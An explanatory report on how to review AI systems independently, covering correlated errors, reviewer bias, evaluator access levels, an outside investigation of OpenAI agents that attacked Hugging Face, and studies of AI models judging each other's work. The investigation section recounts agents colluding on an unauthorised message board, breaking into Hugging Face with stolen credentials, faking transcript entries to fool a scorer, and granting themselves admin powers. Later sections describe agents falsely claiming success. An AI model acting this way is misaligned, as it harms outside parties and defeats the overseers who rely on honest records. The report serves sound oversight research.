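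A reviewer whose errors partly overlap with the builder's is still well worth having. In the 1986 data, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. Fully independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have reduced that to about one, so anyone who multiplies the builder's and reviewer's miss rates together will badly overestimate the protection.

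### Examiners who had heard the answer

The students in the programming experiment had not seen one another's answers, but fingerprint examiners often have seen other examiners' conclusions. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested how this affects them in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*.

Researchers recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each examiner, they took from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real criminal case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners had agreed months earlier to be tested at some unknown date, so they took this for ordinary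 work. Their instructions were to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

One examiner again called the prints a match. Three now called them a definite non-match, and another decided there was too little information to tell. All four who changed their minds moved towards the conclusion they had just heard.

The experiment had only five participants, used a strong story, and had no comparison group that judged old prints again without it. Some examiners would have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same evidence again reached a different conclusion about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of four or more changes among five examiners is about 1 in 2,000, so ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that a stated conclusion can sway an expert, but it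 doesn't show how much a paragraph in a system card would sway an AI evaluator. That effect is presumably smaller.

Investigators of the Madrid error could reconstruct what the first examiner saw before and after he had a suspect. The FBI had matched a blurred print on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon (outlined in *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work*, Los Angeles Times, 2006). Spanish police later matched it to another man. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the examiner had marked seven features of the blurred print before he searched the database. Once he had Mayfield's print beside it, he changed five of those readings to fit Mayfield's print better, although four of the five original readings were correct.

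Two more FBI examiners agreed with the first, and both knew his conclusion. One of them, the unit chief, admitted that his respect for his colleagues had biased his review. An expert appointed by the court also agreed, and although he was independent of the FBI, he too knew its conclusion.

The inspectors put much of the blame on an extraordinary resemblance between the two men's fingerprints, and they did not find enough evidence that the formal verifier had gone wrong because he knew the first result. A very hard case can mislead several people separately, as happened with the programmers. But the inspectors were troubled that the unit chief had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier in his three years in the job. His unit had made thousands of identifications in that time, so either the first examiners were exceptionally careful or the verifiers were missing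 mistakes.

### Judge first, combine later

A reviewer who has reached her own view still has to decide how to respond to the builder's. Philosophers call this the problem of *peer disagreement*. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have equally good records at this sort of sum. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. It would be absurd for the first to treat her own answer as proof that the other made a mistake.

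Under Christensen's *Independence* principle, when you assess how much weight to give another person's opinion in deciding whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning behind yours. Otherwise you could dismiss any number of experts because they disagree with you.

Christensen also explains why the friend's answer is valuable. It gives you a check that your own answer can't, because she worked from the same bill and might have caught your mistake. If she also gets $43, you should become more confident. Christensen is writing about people who have already formed their opinions, so he doesn't discuss what happens if she sees your answer first. But if she had seen your $43 before doing the sum, her agreement would be weaker evidence that it was correct. The same problem arises when a reviewer reads the builder's conclusion first.

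The principle also applies to builders. A builder that responds to a bad finding with "our model stays on task, so your test must be broken" is making the first friend's mistake. But it may argue that its method was better. In Christensen's example, a diner works out the bill on paper, checks it several times with a calculator, and then hears a friend announce $45. The diner can reasonably suspect that the friend is joking or unwell. Her argument is based on how carefully she worked, and she could have made it before she saw the bill. Likewise, a builder can fairly reply "we ran 10,000 jobs and you ran 50", because that argument doesn't depend on what either side found.

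Philosophers still argue about the details of the independence principle. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen (2020) concedes that existing versions tend to be vague and that a precise one is hard to write. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples and revises the principle to avoid them. A reviewer needs only the principle's modest core, that nobody should dismiss a dissenting opinion merely by restating the conclusion it disputes.

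A person can combine two opinions without averaging them. The philosopher Thomas Kelly described a case in which two equally reliable people study the same evidence. One puts the chance of some claim at 20 per cent, which is what the evidence supports, and the other puts it at 80. If both settle on 50, they seem to have disregarded the evidence. Christensen replies that the person who misread the evidence still has good reason to go back to it, and that an onlooker who has the evidence as well as both opinions should end up somewhere below 50. A regulator with two conflicting reports on a model is in the onlooker's position, so she should ask for the transcripts before she considers averaging the two conclusions.

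Two people can also agree and both be wrong. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence again supports 20 per cent, but one person says 70 and the other 90, and they compromise on 80.

### The builder's opinion, and the ignorant outsider

The builder's opinion is evidence, and in the worked example it lowered the chance of a serious fault from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent. But if a reviewer starts from that opinion, readers may count it twice. Suppose she begins with the builder's 2.2 per cent, finds nothing that changes her mind, and issues a clean report. A reader who takes this for a separate judgement will put the risk at 0.4 per cent, although her report may add little to the builder's. If she forms her judgement before reading the builder's, the reader can use both opinions and count each once.

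An outsider who knows little about the system can catch as many of the builder's missed faults as an expert does, despite the objection that such a reviewer will only add noise. An expert who misses 20 per cent of faults, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the builder's, catches 8 of the 20 faulty systems that the builder passed. An outsider who misses 60 per cent of faults also catches 8 if those misses are unrelated to the builder's.

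The example included no false alarms, but people who know little about a system raise many. If the outsider also objects to 10 per cent of the sound systems, she will raise 90 false alarms along with her 8 real ones, so about eleven in twelve of her objections will be wrong. She should therefore compare her judgement with the builder's explanation before publishing a finding. She should still form that judgement separately first, because skipping this step would lose the 8 real alarms as well as the 90 false ones.

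Knight and Leveson would add that separation alone is not enough. They note that hardware engineers study how components fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than leaving diversity to chance. By the same logic, a builder that relies on automated tests would gain more from a reviewer who reads transcripts by hand than from one who runs another automated test.

### Revealing context in stages

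The most serious objection is that the builder knows the system best. A reviewer who doesn't know that an agent has permission to read the neighbouring folder will count permitted actions as straying. She needs to know about that permission on the first day, but she doesn't need to know then that the builder counted no cases of straying.

Forensic scientists control the order in which an examiner learns things, a practice often called *sequential unmasking*. Fingerprint examiners have long had a basic form of it in their standard method, which requires them to analyse the print from the crime scene before comparing it with a suspect's. The examiner in the Madrid case did so, but he told the inspectors that he habitually disregarded that analysis once he began to compare. FBI rules did not require him to record the analysis or explain why he had changed it.

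After the error, a panel of fingerprint experts recommended detailed notes at every step and *blind verification*, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also said that when the Spanish police disagreed, the FBI should have found out the full basis for their disagreement before recommitting to its own conclusion, and then given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position.

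Someone reviewing an AI agent could start with the wording of the claim, a list of what the agent is allowed to access or change, and the model itself. After recording how she thinks the agent might overstep and what her own first tests found, she could read the builder's test designs, then its transcripts, and finally its totals and conclusions. She may change her mind at any point, and often should, because the builder will sometimes have a good explanation. But she keeps her earlier assessment and notes what changed it, so that readers can tell whether she corrected a mistake or just gave in to the builder.

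This precaution is sensible but has had little direct testing. Dror and colleagues measured the harm that context can do but did not test a remedy. No one can cleanly separate facts from conclusions, either. A manual that lists three known shortcuts is factual, but it will draw the reviewer's attention to those three and away from a fourth. A reviewer who has only four days, as SecureBio did, can't rediscover everything the builder knows, but she can still write a page of predictions before she opens the system card.

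## How a separate review is carried out

After writing down her predictions, a reviewer has to decide how to test them. She can read the builder's evidence, re-run its tests, write new ones, go through transcripts and logs, or examine training records and talk to staff. Each method takes more time and needs more cooperation from the builder than the one before it.

### From documents to staff interviews

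Reading the builder's evidence takes the least work of any method, and it can show that the test tasks were too easy or that the summary overstated the results. But the reviewer can't tell whether someone miscounted or left out a bad run without saying so, because the documents would look much the same if they had.

Re-running the builder's tests catches miscounts, lucky runs and selective reporting. The reviewer needs the same version of the model, which the builder may have replaced. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should keep access to a version even after an update replaces it. However, a re-run repeats any fault in the test's design, such as a harness with no network connection.

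New tests can expose faults in the design because the reviewer chooses the tasks and temptations. However, she learns only how the model behaves in situations she thought of and had the resources to set up. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a batch of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched together, some of which could run for days. Few outside testers could have set up anything similar.

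Transcripts and logs show what agents did in completed work. They may also include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which can help a reviewer tell whether the model failed at a task or declined to do it. But the records may have gaps, someone at the company usually decides which ones the reviewer gets, and an agent with enough access can alter them.

Training records can show where a behaviour came from, while tests of the finished model might show only the behaviour itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the practice site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator's powers, changed the time and was rewarded for it.

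The reviewer can interview staff to learn what nobody wrote down, such as how they assembled a set of transcripts or what they did about an early warning. But people forget, guess and protect their colleagues, so the reviewer needs records to check their answers against.

### The steps of a review

The claim that a model "does not take actions outside its task" is hard to refute, because the builder can always say that an awkward action was part of the task. The reviewer therefore starts by restating it in a form that an outsider could show to be false, such as "In coding jobs with this list of permissions, this version of the model, at maximum effort, uses a file, account or machine that is not on the list in at most 1 job in 100." Ideally the builder accepts the wording before testing starts.

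Next she writes down what would count against the claim. If the true rate is 1 in 100, she should expect about three cases in 300 jobs, but she could easily see five. She would see seven or more only about 3 per cent of the time, so she might decide in advance to reject the claim if she sees seven or more. She also has to settle borderline cases, such as whether it counts if the agent lists the contents of a neighbouring folder without opening anything. She should also name any action so serious that a single case would matter whatever the rate, such as breaking into another company's computers.

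The reviewer specifies in her access request the model version, settings, records and people she needs. She should request records by rule, for instance "every transcript from these two weeks in which an agent used the network", because if she asks for "the relevant transcripts", the builder decides what is relevant. She keeps a copy of the request and any refusals.

The reviewer runs her own tests before comparing her totals with the builder's. Suppose she counted nine cases and the builder counted none. They exchange transcripts and find that in five of her nine, the agent had only listed a folder's contents. The claim fails if those five count, but holds if only the other four do. By then, both the builder and the reviewer would find it hard to judge folder listings fairly, so it helps if they agreed beforehand on whether to count them.

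Finally, she records what she could not check. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested" where they relied on the company's word. One example is OpenAI's account of how it erased an earlier set of the agents' messages on 6 July.

### Two scales of depth

In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales that would let a reviewer state briefly how deep a review went. Charnock and colleagues grade the access an outside evaluator gets when testing for dangerous capabilities, based on what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

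| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send it prompts and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all of its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

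The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. Charnock and colleagues match three standards mentioned in the code to their access levels: "best practice" is AL1, "the state of the art" is AL2, and "more innovative" processes are AL3. Under this matching, a builder that gave the least access on the scale could truthfully say it had followed best practice.

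The time reviewers get also varies, from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, she takes less on trust and examines the whole company.

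AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for builders of advanced AI. AAL-2 requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements, and they think the leading companies should aim for it soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Readers of today's audits have to allow for the possibility that the company deceived the auditor about something important, because an auditor could rule that out only at AAL-4.

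An evaluator could have AL3 access and still reach a poor conclusion, for instance by running badly designed tests. A high assurance level also requires evidence from outside the model, such as records of who approved a release and how the company divided its computing power. Assurance can go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important one changes.

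### Weak elicitation and the cost of access

A reviewer with little access is liable to understate a danger, because she may never see the model's full ability. Suppose a model in skilled hands can complete 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and its builder regards a score of 20 or more as dangerous. A reviewer with four days and a clumsy harness gets it to complete 12. She truthfully reports 12, and her readers conclude that the model is safely below the danger threshold. Her score is only a minimum, however, because the model may have failed some tasks only because she didn't find the right approach.

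Charnock and colleagues describe how access affects that score. The safeguards on a public product can block a task the model can do, and limits on use can prevent the reviewer from running enough trials for a reliable result. She will learn more from a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, with the builder's filters switched off. Too little access can also lead her to overstate a danger, because she has less time to repeat a surprising result and less context for interpreting it.

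OpenAI's figures on its own agents suggest that a test's set-up can greatly affect how they behave. In the July tests, agents were more likely to join the unauthorised message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into computer systems during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions.

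If an agent strayed in one job in ten under research conditions, a hundredfold drop in the public product would leave one in a thousand. A reviewer who ran 300 jobs on the product would then have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no straying. Her finding could be right for the product but badly underestimate how often the same model strays inside the company. The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigators did not check it.

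Builders have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to defeat the filters, and an expert can work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff away from other work.

Charnock and colleagues think builders can manage most of this with precautions that other industries use. A builder can let an evaluator analyse a model's internal workings through a controlled connection without giving her a copy. It can issue accounts that expire, log every file she opens, and keep sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

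Such precautions can make a review less accurate. The Hugging Face investigators studied the records at OpenAI's offices but did some of the writing elsewhere, and they acknowledge in several footnotes that they could not go back to confirm a detail. In one case, they never established whether an agent had carried out a risky experiment it had agreed to perform.

### Inside the Hugging Face investigation

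OpenAI divided the outside work on the July attack between two groups. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done on the OpenAI and Hugging Face networks, according to OpenAI (2026). METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved and why.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did that second job with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, which made six days in all. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

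The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, probably because nearly all the transcripts come from those days.

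The scope excluded everything else, including OpenAI's safeguards, the causes in training and the company's handling of the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced it to agents that were using a shared software store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. An outside investigator would want to know why they gave that advice, but the three reviewers had no mandate to look into it.

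#### Finding out what was missing

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. The investigators asked for more, and received about 200 more transcripts and, late on their last planned day, the full record of the board. Its 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

The investigators still didn't know how much of the activity their transcripts covered. On the second visit, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. Its staff had collected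 the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the search had missed most of it.

The investigators had already asked for a more complete set of transcripts, but OpenAI had said it would take too long to put together. OpenAI now supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose transcripts in which the agent had used the main message board during the attack period. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of nearly all the rest.

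The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had published after the two days they had planned, their answer to the question about concealment would have left this out.

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Nor could they test the main model involved, an experimental one trained to be unusually persistent, because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away. A single grade on Charnock and colleagues' scale would describe this access badly, because the investigators had less access to that model than AL1 provides but read over a thousand unredacted transcripts with the full chain of thought, which few outside evaluators see.

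#### What the agents did

Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, noticed one another's traces in the shared software store, and started leaving messages there.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check and would have accepted the strings. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the supposed scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it.

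About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the experimental model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sells a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Many wrote in their chain of thought that Hugging Face was off limits, but this seldom stopped them. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

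At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked entries, in which the recorded command or its output was not the real one. All were small, obvious experiments. The agents nearly always reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, and rarely about fooling people.

### Where the two accounts differ

METR and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI had used the investigators' work to prepare its report, but the investigators had not seen that report. One of them recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they started a week before OpenAI gave a public talk about the attack. The two reports agree on the main events but differ on several points.

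One disagreement is about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they mostly wanted to understand the scorer. METR's evidence comes from an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the evidence only slightly favours METR's reading. The motive affects what a builder should do next, because keeping solutions away from agents would not deter one that was trying to learn how the scorer worked.

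The reports are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But the investigators found faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have been referring to a different set of logs, or to training runs rather than the attack. Someone with access to both could find out by comparing a few of the 96 transcripts with the logs.

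Two smaller differences concern numbers. One is how many working login credentials for Hugging Face an agent found at about 9.40 on the morning of 10 July, after somebody had left them exposed online. METR counts two and OpenAI counts 14. OpenAI's figure is probably more accurate, because the investigators concentrated on the agents' behaviour and relied on the two companies for some technical details.

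The reports also differ on how many tasks were impossible. METR cites an estimate by the people who wrote the test that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be completed through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. If every solution had used the specified flaw, at most 22 per cent of the tasks could be impossible. But OpenAI's scoring did not check which route a model had taken, so models may have solved some of the impossible tasks another way.

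OpenAI's report also covers events that the investigators did not examine. It traces the agents' use of improvised message boards back to May and describes how agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. According to the report, OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The investigators' scope did not include confirming claims in OpenAI's report, so METR's report provides no support for the claim about monitoring.

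### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. The agents had also communicated elsewhere, and some transcripts had gaps or stopped early. Because the agents had learned to fake entries, the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler forgeries. They had also left most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered unreliable.

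OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report mentions it. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

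Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. One, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on an online forum, accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation while tightly limiting what the investigators could do. The commenter wanted them to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American air crash.

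METR had recently described a much fuller inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and would judge whether the builder's planned remedies would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months, but says a narrower investigation can establish the basic facts sooner.

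## AI systems as reviewers

The investigators used AI agents to read most of the Hugging Face transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators were from outside OpenAI, but they relied mainly on a model that OpenAI had built.

AI systems now check a lot of other AI systems' work, including code, test transcripts and actions that an agent is about to take. If the builder writes the reviewer's instructions and decides what to do with its findings, the check is internal, even if the reviewing model comes from a rival, and the builder should describe it that way. The check can still be separate in a narrower sense if the reviewer's mistakes differ from those of the model that did the work (the *author*). The two models share mistakes when they learned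 the same things in training. Mistakes also pass from author to reviewer through the *context*, which is all the text a model can read when it answers, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far.

| Reviewer | What it shares with the author | Errors likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Training, instructions, every earlier step and the reasons given for it | Misread instructions, gaps in knowledge, choices the author has already justified |
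| Same model, fresh context | Training, plus any instructions or summary that someone passes on | Gaps in knowledge, habits of reasoning |
| Another model from the same company | Probably much of the training data and methods, and often the company's instructions | Gaps in the shared data, the company's assumptions about what is acceptable |
| A model from a different company | Much of the same public text, similar training methods | Widespread misconceptions, faults that are hard for any model to see |

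### The same model in the same conversation

The easiest check is to ask a model whether the work it has just done is good. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much reviewing its own work distorts a model's judgement. They had models write patches (small repairs) for bugs in real software, and ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked. The model that wrote each patch then rated it for correctness.

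When the model rated patches in a new conversation, as proposals from an unnamed source, a random working patch had a 0.99 chance of outscoring a random broken one. This measure, called the AUROC, is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch one turn later in the conversation that had produced it, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

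Some cases were much worse. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but a 0 when it had just leaked the document. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help.

A builder could easily overlook the problem. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patch into the conversation as though the rating model had written it, the score stayed at 0.99. A builder that tests its monitor on stored work from other models would therefore expect a score of 0.99 but get about 0.9 in use.

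### The same model in a fresh context

When a model reviews its own work in a new conversation, it no longer sees the reasoning behind that work, but it still has the same gaps in its knowledge. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them under several conditions. Song scored the reviews from 0 to 100 using F1, a measure that falls with both missed errors and false alarms.

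Reviews in a fresh session averaged 28.6, against 21.7 for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1, too close to 28.6 to establish a difference. Song at first claimed that fresh sessions had a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew the claim after excluding a run whose records might not have been genuine model output. A fresh session affected the ratings in Khullar and colleagues' test more than it affected this search for errors, probably because it removes the influence of earlier statements but can't supply missing knowledge.

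A model may also favour its own work without any memory of producing it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those by people or other models. All three tended to choose their own. If two models had judged each pair only by the same standard of quality, their preferences for their own summaries would have added up to 100 per cent, but the total was higher. GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. As training made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 better at recognising their own writing, their preference for it increased roughly in proportion. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognition causes self-preference.

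Those models are now old, and later work has made the finding less alarming. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in capable models is justified, because their answers are better. Harmful self-preference persists on tasks that the judge gets wrong. Those are the tasks where a builder that asks a model to review its own work needs help, so the result is only partly reassuring. Having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict reduced the harm.

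Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 and rated one another's sets. Seven gave their own sets higher average marks. This preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

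Chae and colleagues then added labels. Sets marked "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets marked as another model's, regardless of who had chosen them, and all ten judges shifted in that direction. By contrast, Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model in a fresh context that it had written some insecure code barely changed its rating of the code. Perhaps a label matters more for story ideas because a judge has little other information to use. Either way, the reviewer seldom needs to know who the author was.

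Review also helps less when the author has already checked the work carefully. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not. Claude spent 86 seconds per task on its first attempt, more than twice as long as GPT-5.5, and had probably already caught most of the problems a reviewer could find by reading the code.

### Another model from the same company

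*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. This rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models that shared a basic design. In a second set, which had 71 models, being from the same company raised the rate by only 2 points. A developer that chooses another company's model as a reviewer instead of one of its own therefore avoids some shared errors, but most of the overlap also exists between models from different companies.

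Shared errors distort marking because a judge with a misconception will mark the same misconception as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models' mistakes are with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. The score is 0 when mistakes are unrelated and rises towards 1 as more of them coincide.

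Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. A large Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that proving similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

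The Hugging Face work is a useful example of AI review in a real investigation rather than on exam questions, because GPT-5.6 Sol read more than a thousand transcripts from a related model, OpenAI's experimental model, and over a hundred from agents running on Sol itself. METR reports that its analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

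The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account never plainly called this malicious or deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out because Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack.

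They thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read that much in six days. They had no comparison with another company's model, so they could not tell how many of the errors came from using a sibling model and how many any AI reviewer would have made.

### A model from a different company

More capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for company and design, and Goel and colleagues found it among 130 models, comparing only those from different developers. In Kim and colleagues' collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. For one Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99 per cent. Neither company has announced a connection between the two,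 but models sold under different brand names may be the same model.

A more recent test gives little sign that the problem has eased. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If a builder polls several companies' models and reports that they agree, the answer they agree on may be a shared mistake.

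Overlooking the same fault in a piece of work, however, is different from giving the same wrong answer in an exam. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 150 planted errors and also gave them to outside reviewers. In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so 65 were missed by both. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, and the difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. GPT-5.4 found 43 per cent of all the errors but only 31 per cent of those that Claude had missed.

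One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 57 per cent of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 43 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come as much from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer as from using another company's model. A small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than Claude reviewing itself. The outside models also made errors of their own. They sometimes reported that a real tool or feature did not exist, apparently because they had not learned about it in training.

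This is a small study by a single author, and a computer program matched the findings to the errors. The answer key was in Korean, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's correct findings. The result suggests that adding a different, capable model helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### When the author says it succeeded

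An agent usually finishes with a message saying what it has done, and a reviewer may believe it without checking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell genuine successes from false claims of success on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork, even when the judge had the full correct specification of the task, which the agent had lacked. The judges also rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. A developer who chose between agents by these scores would therefore favour the ones that hid their failures.

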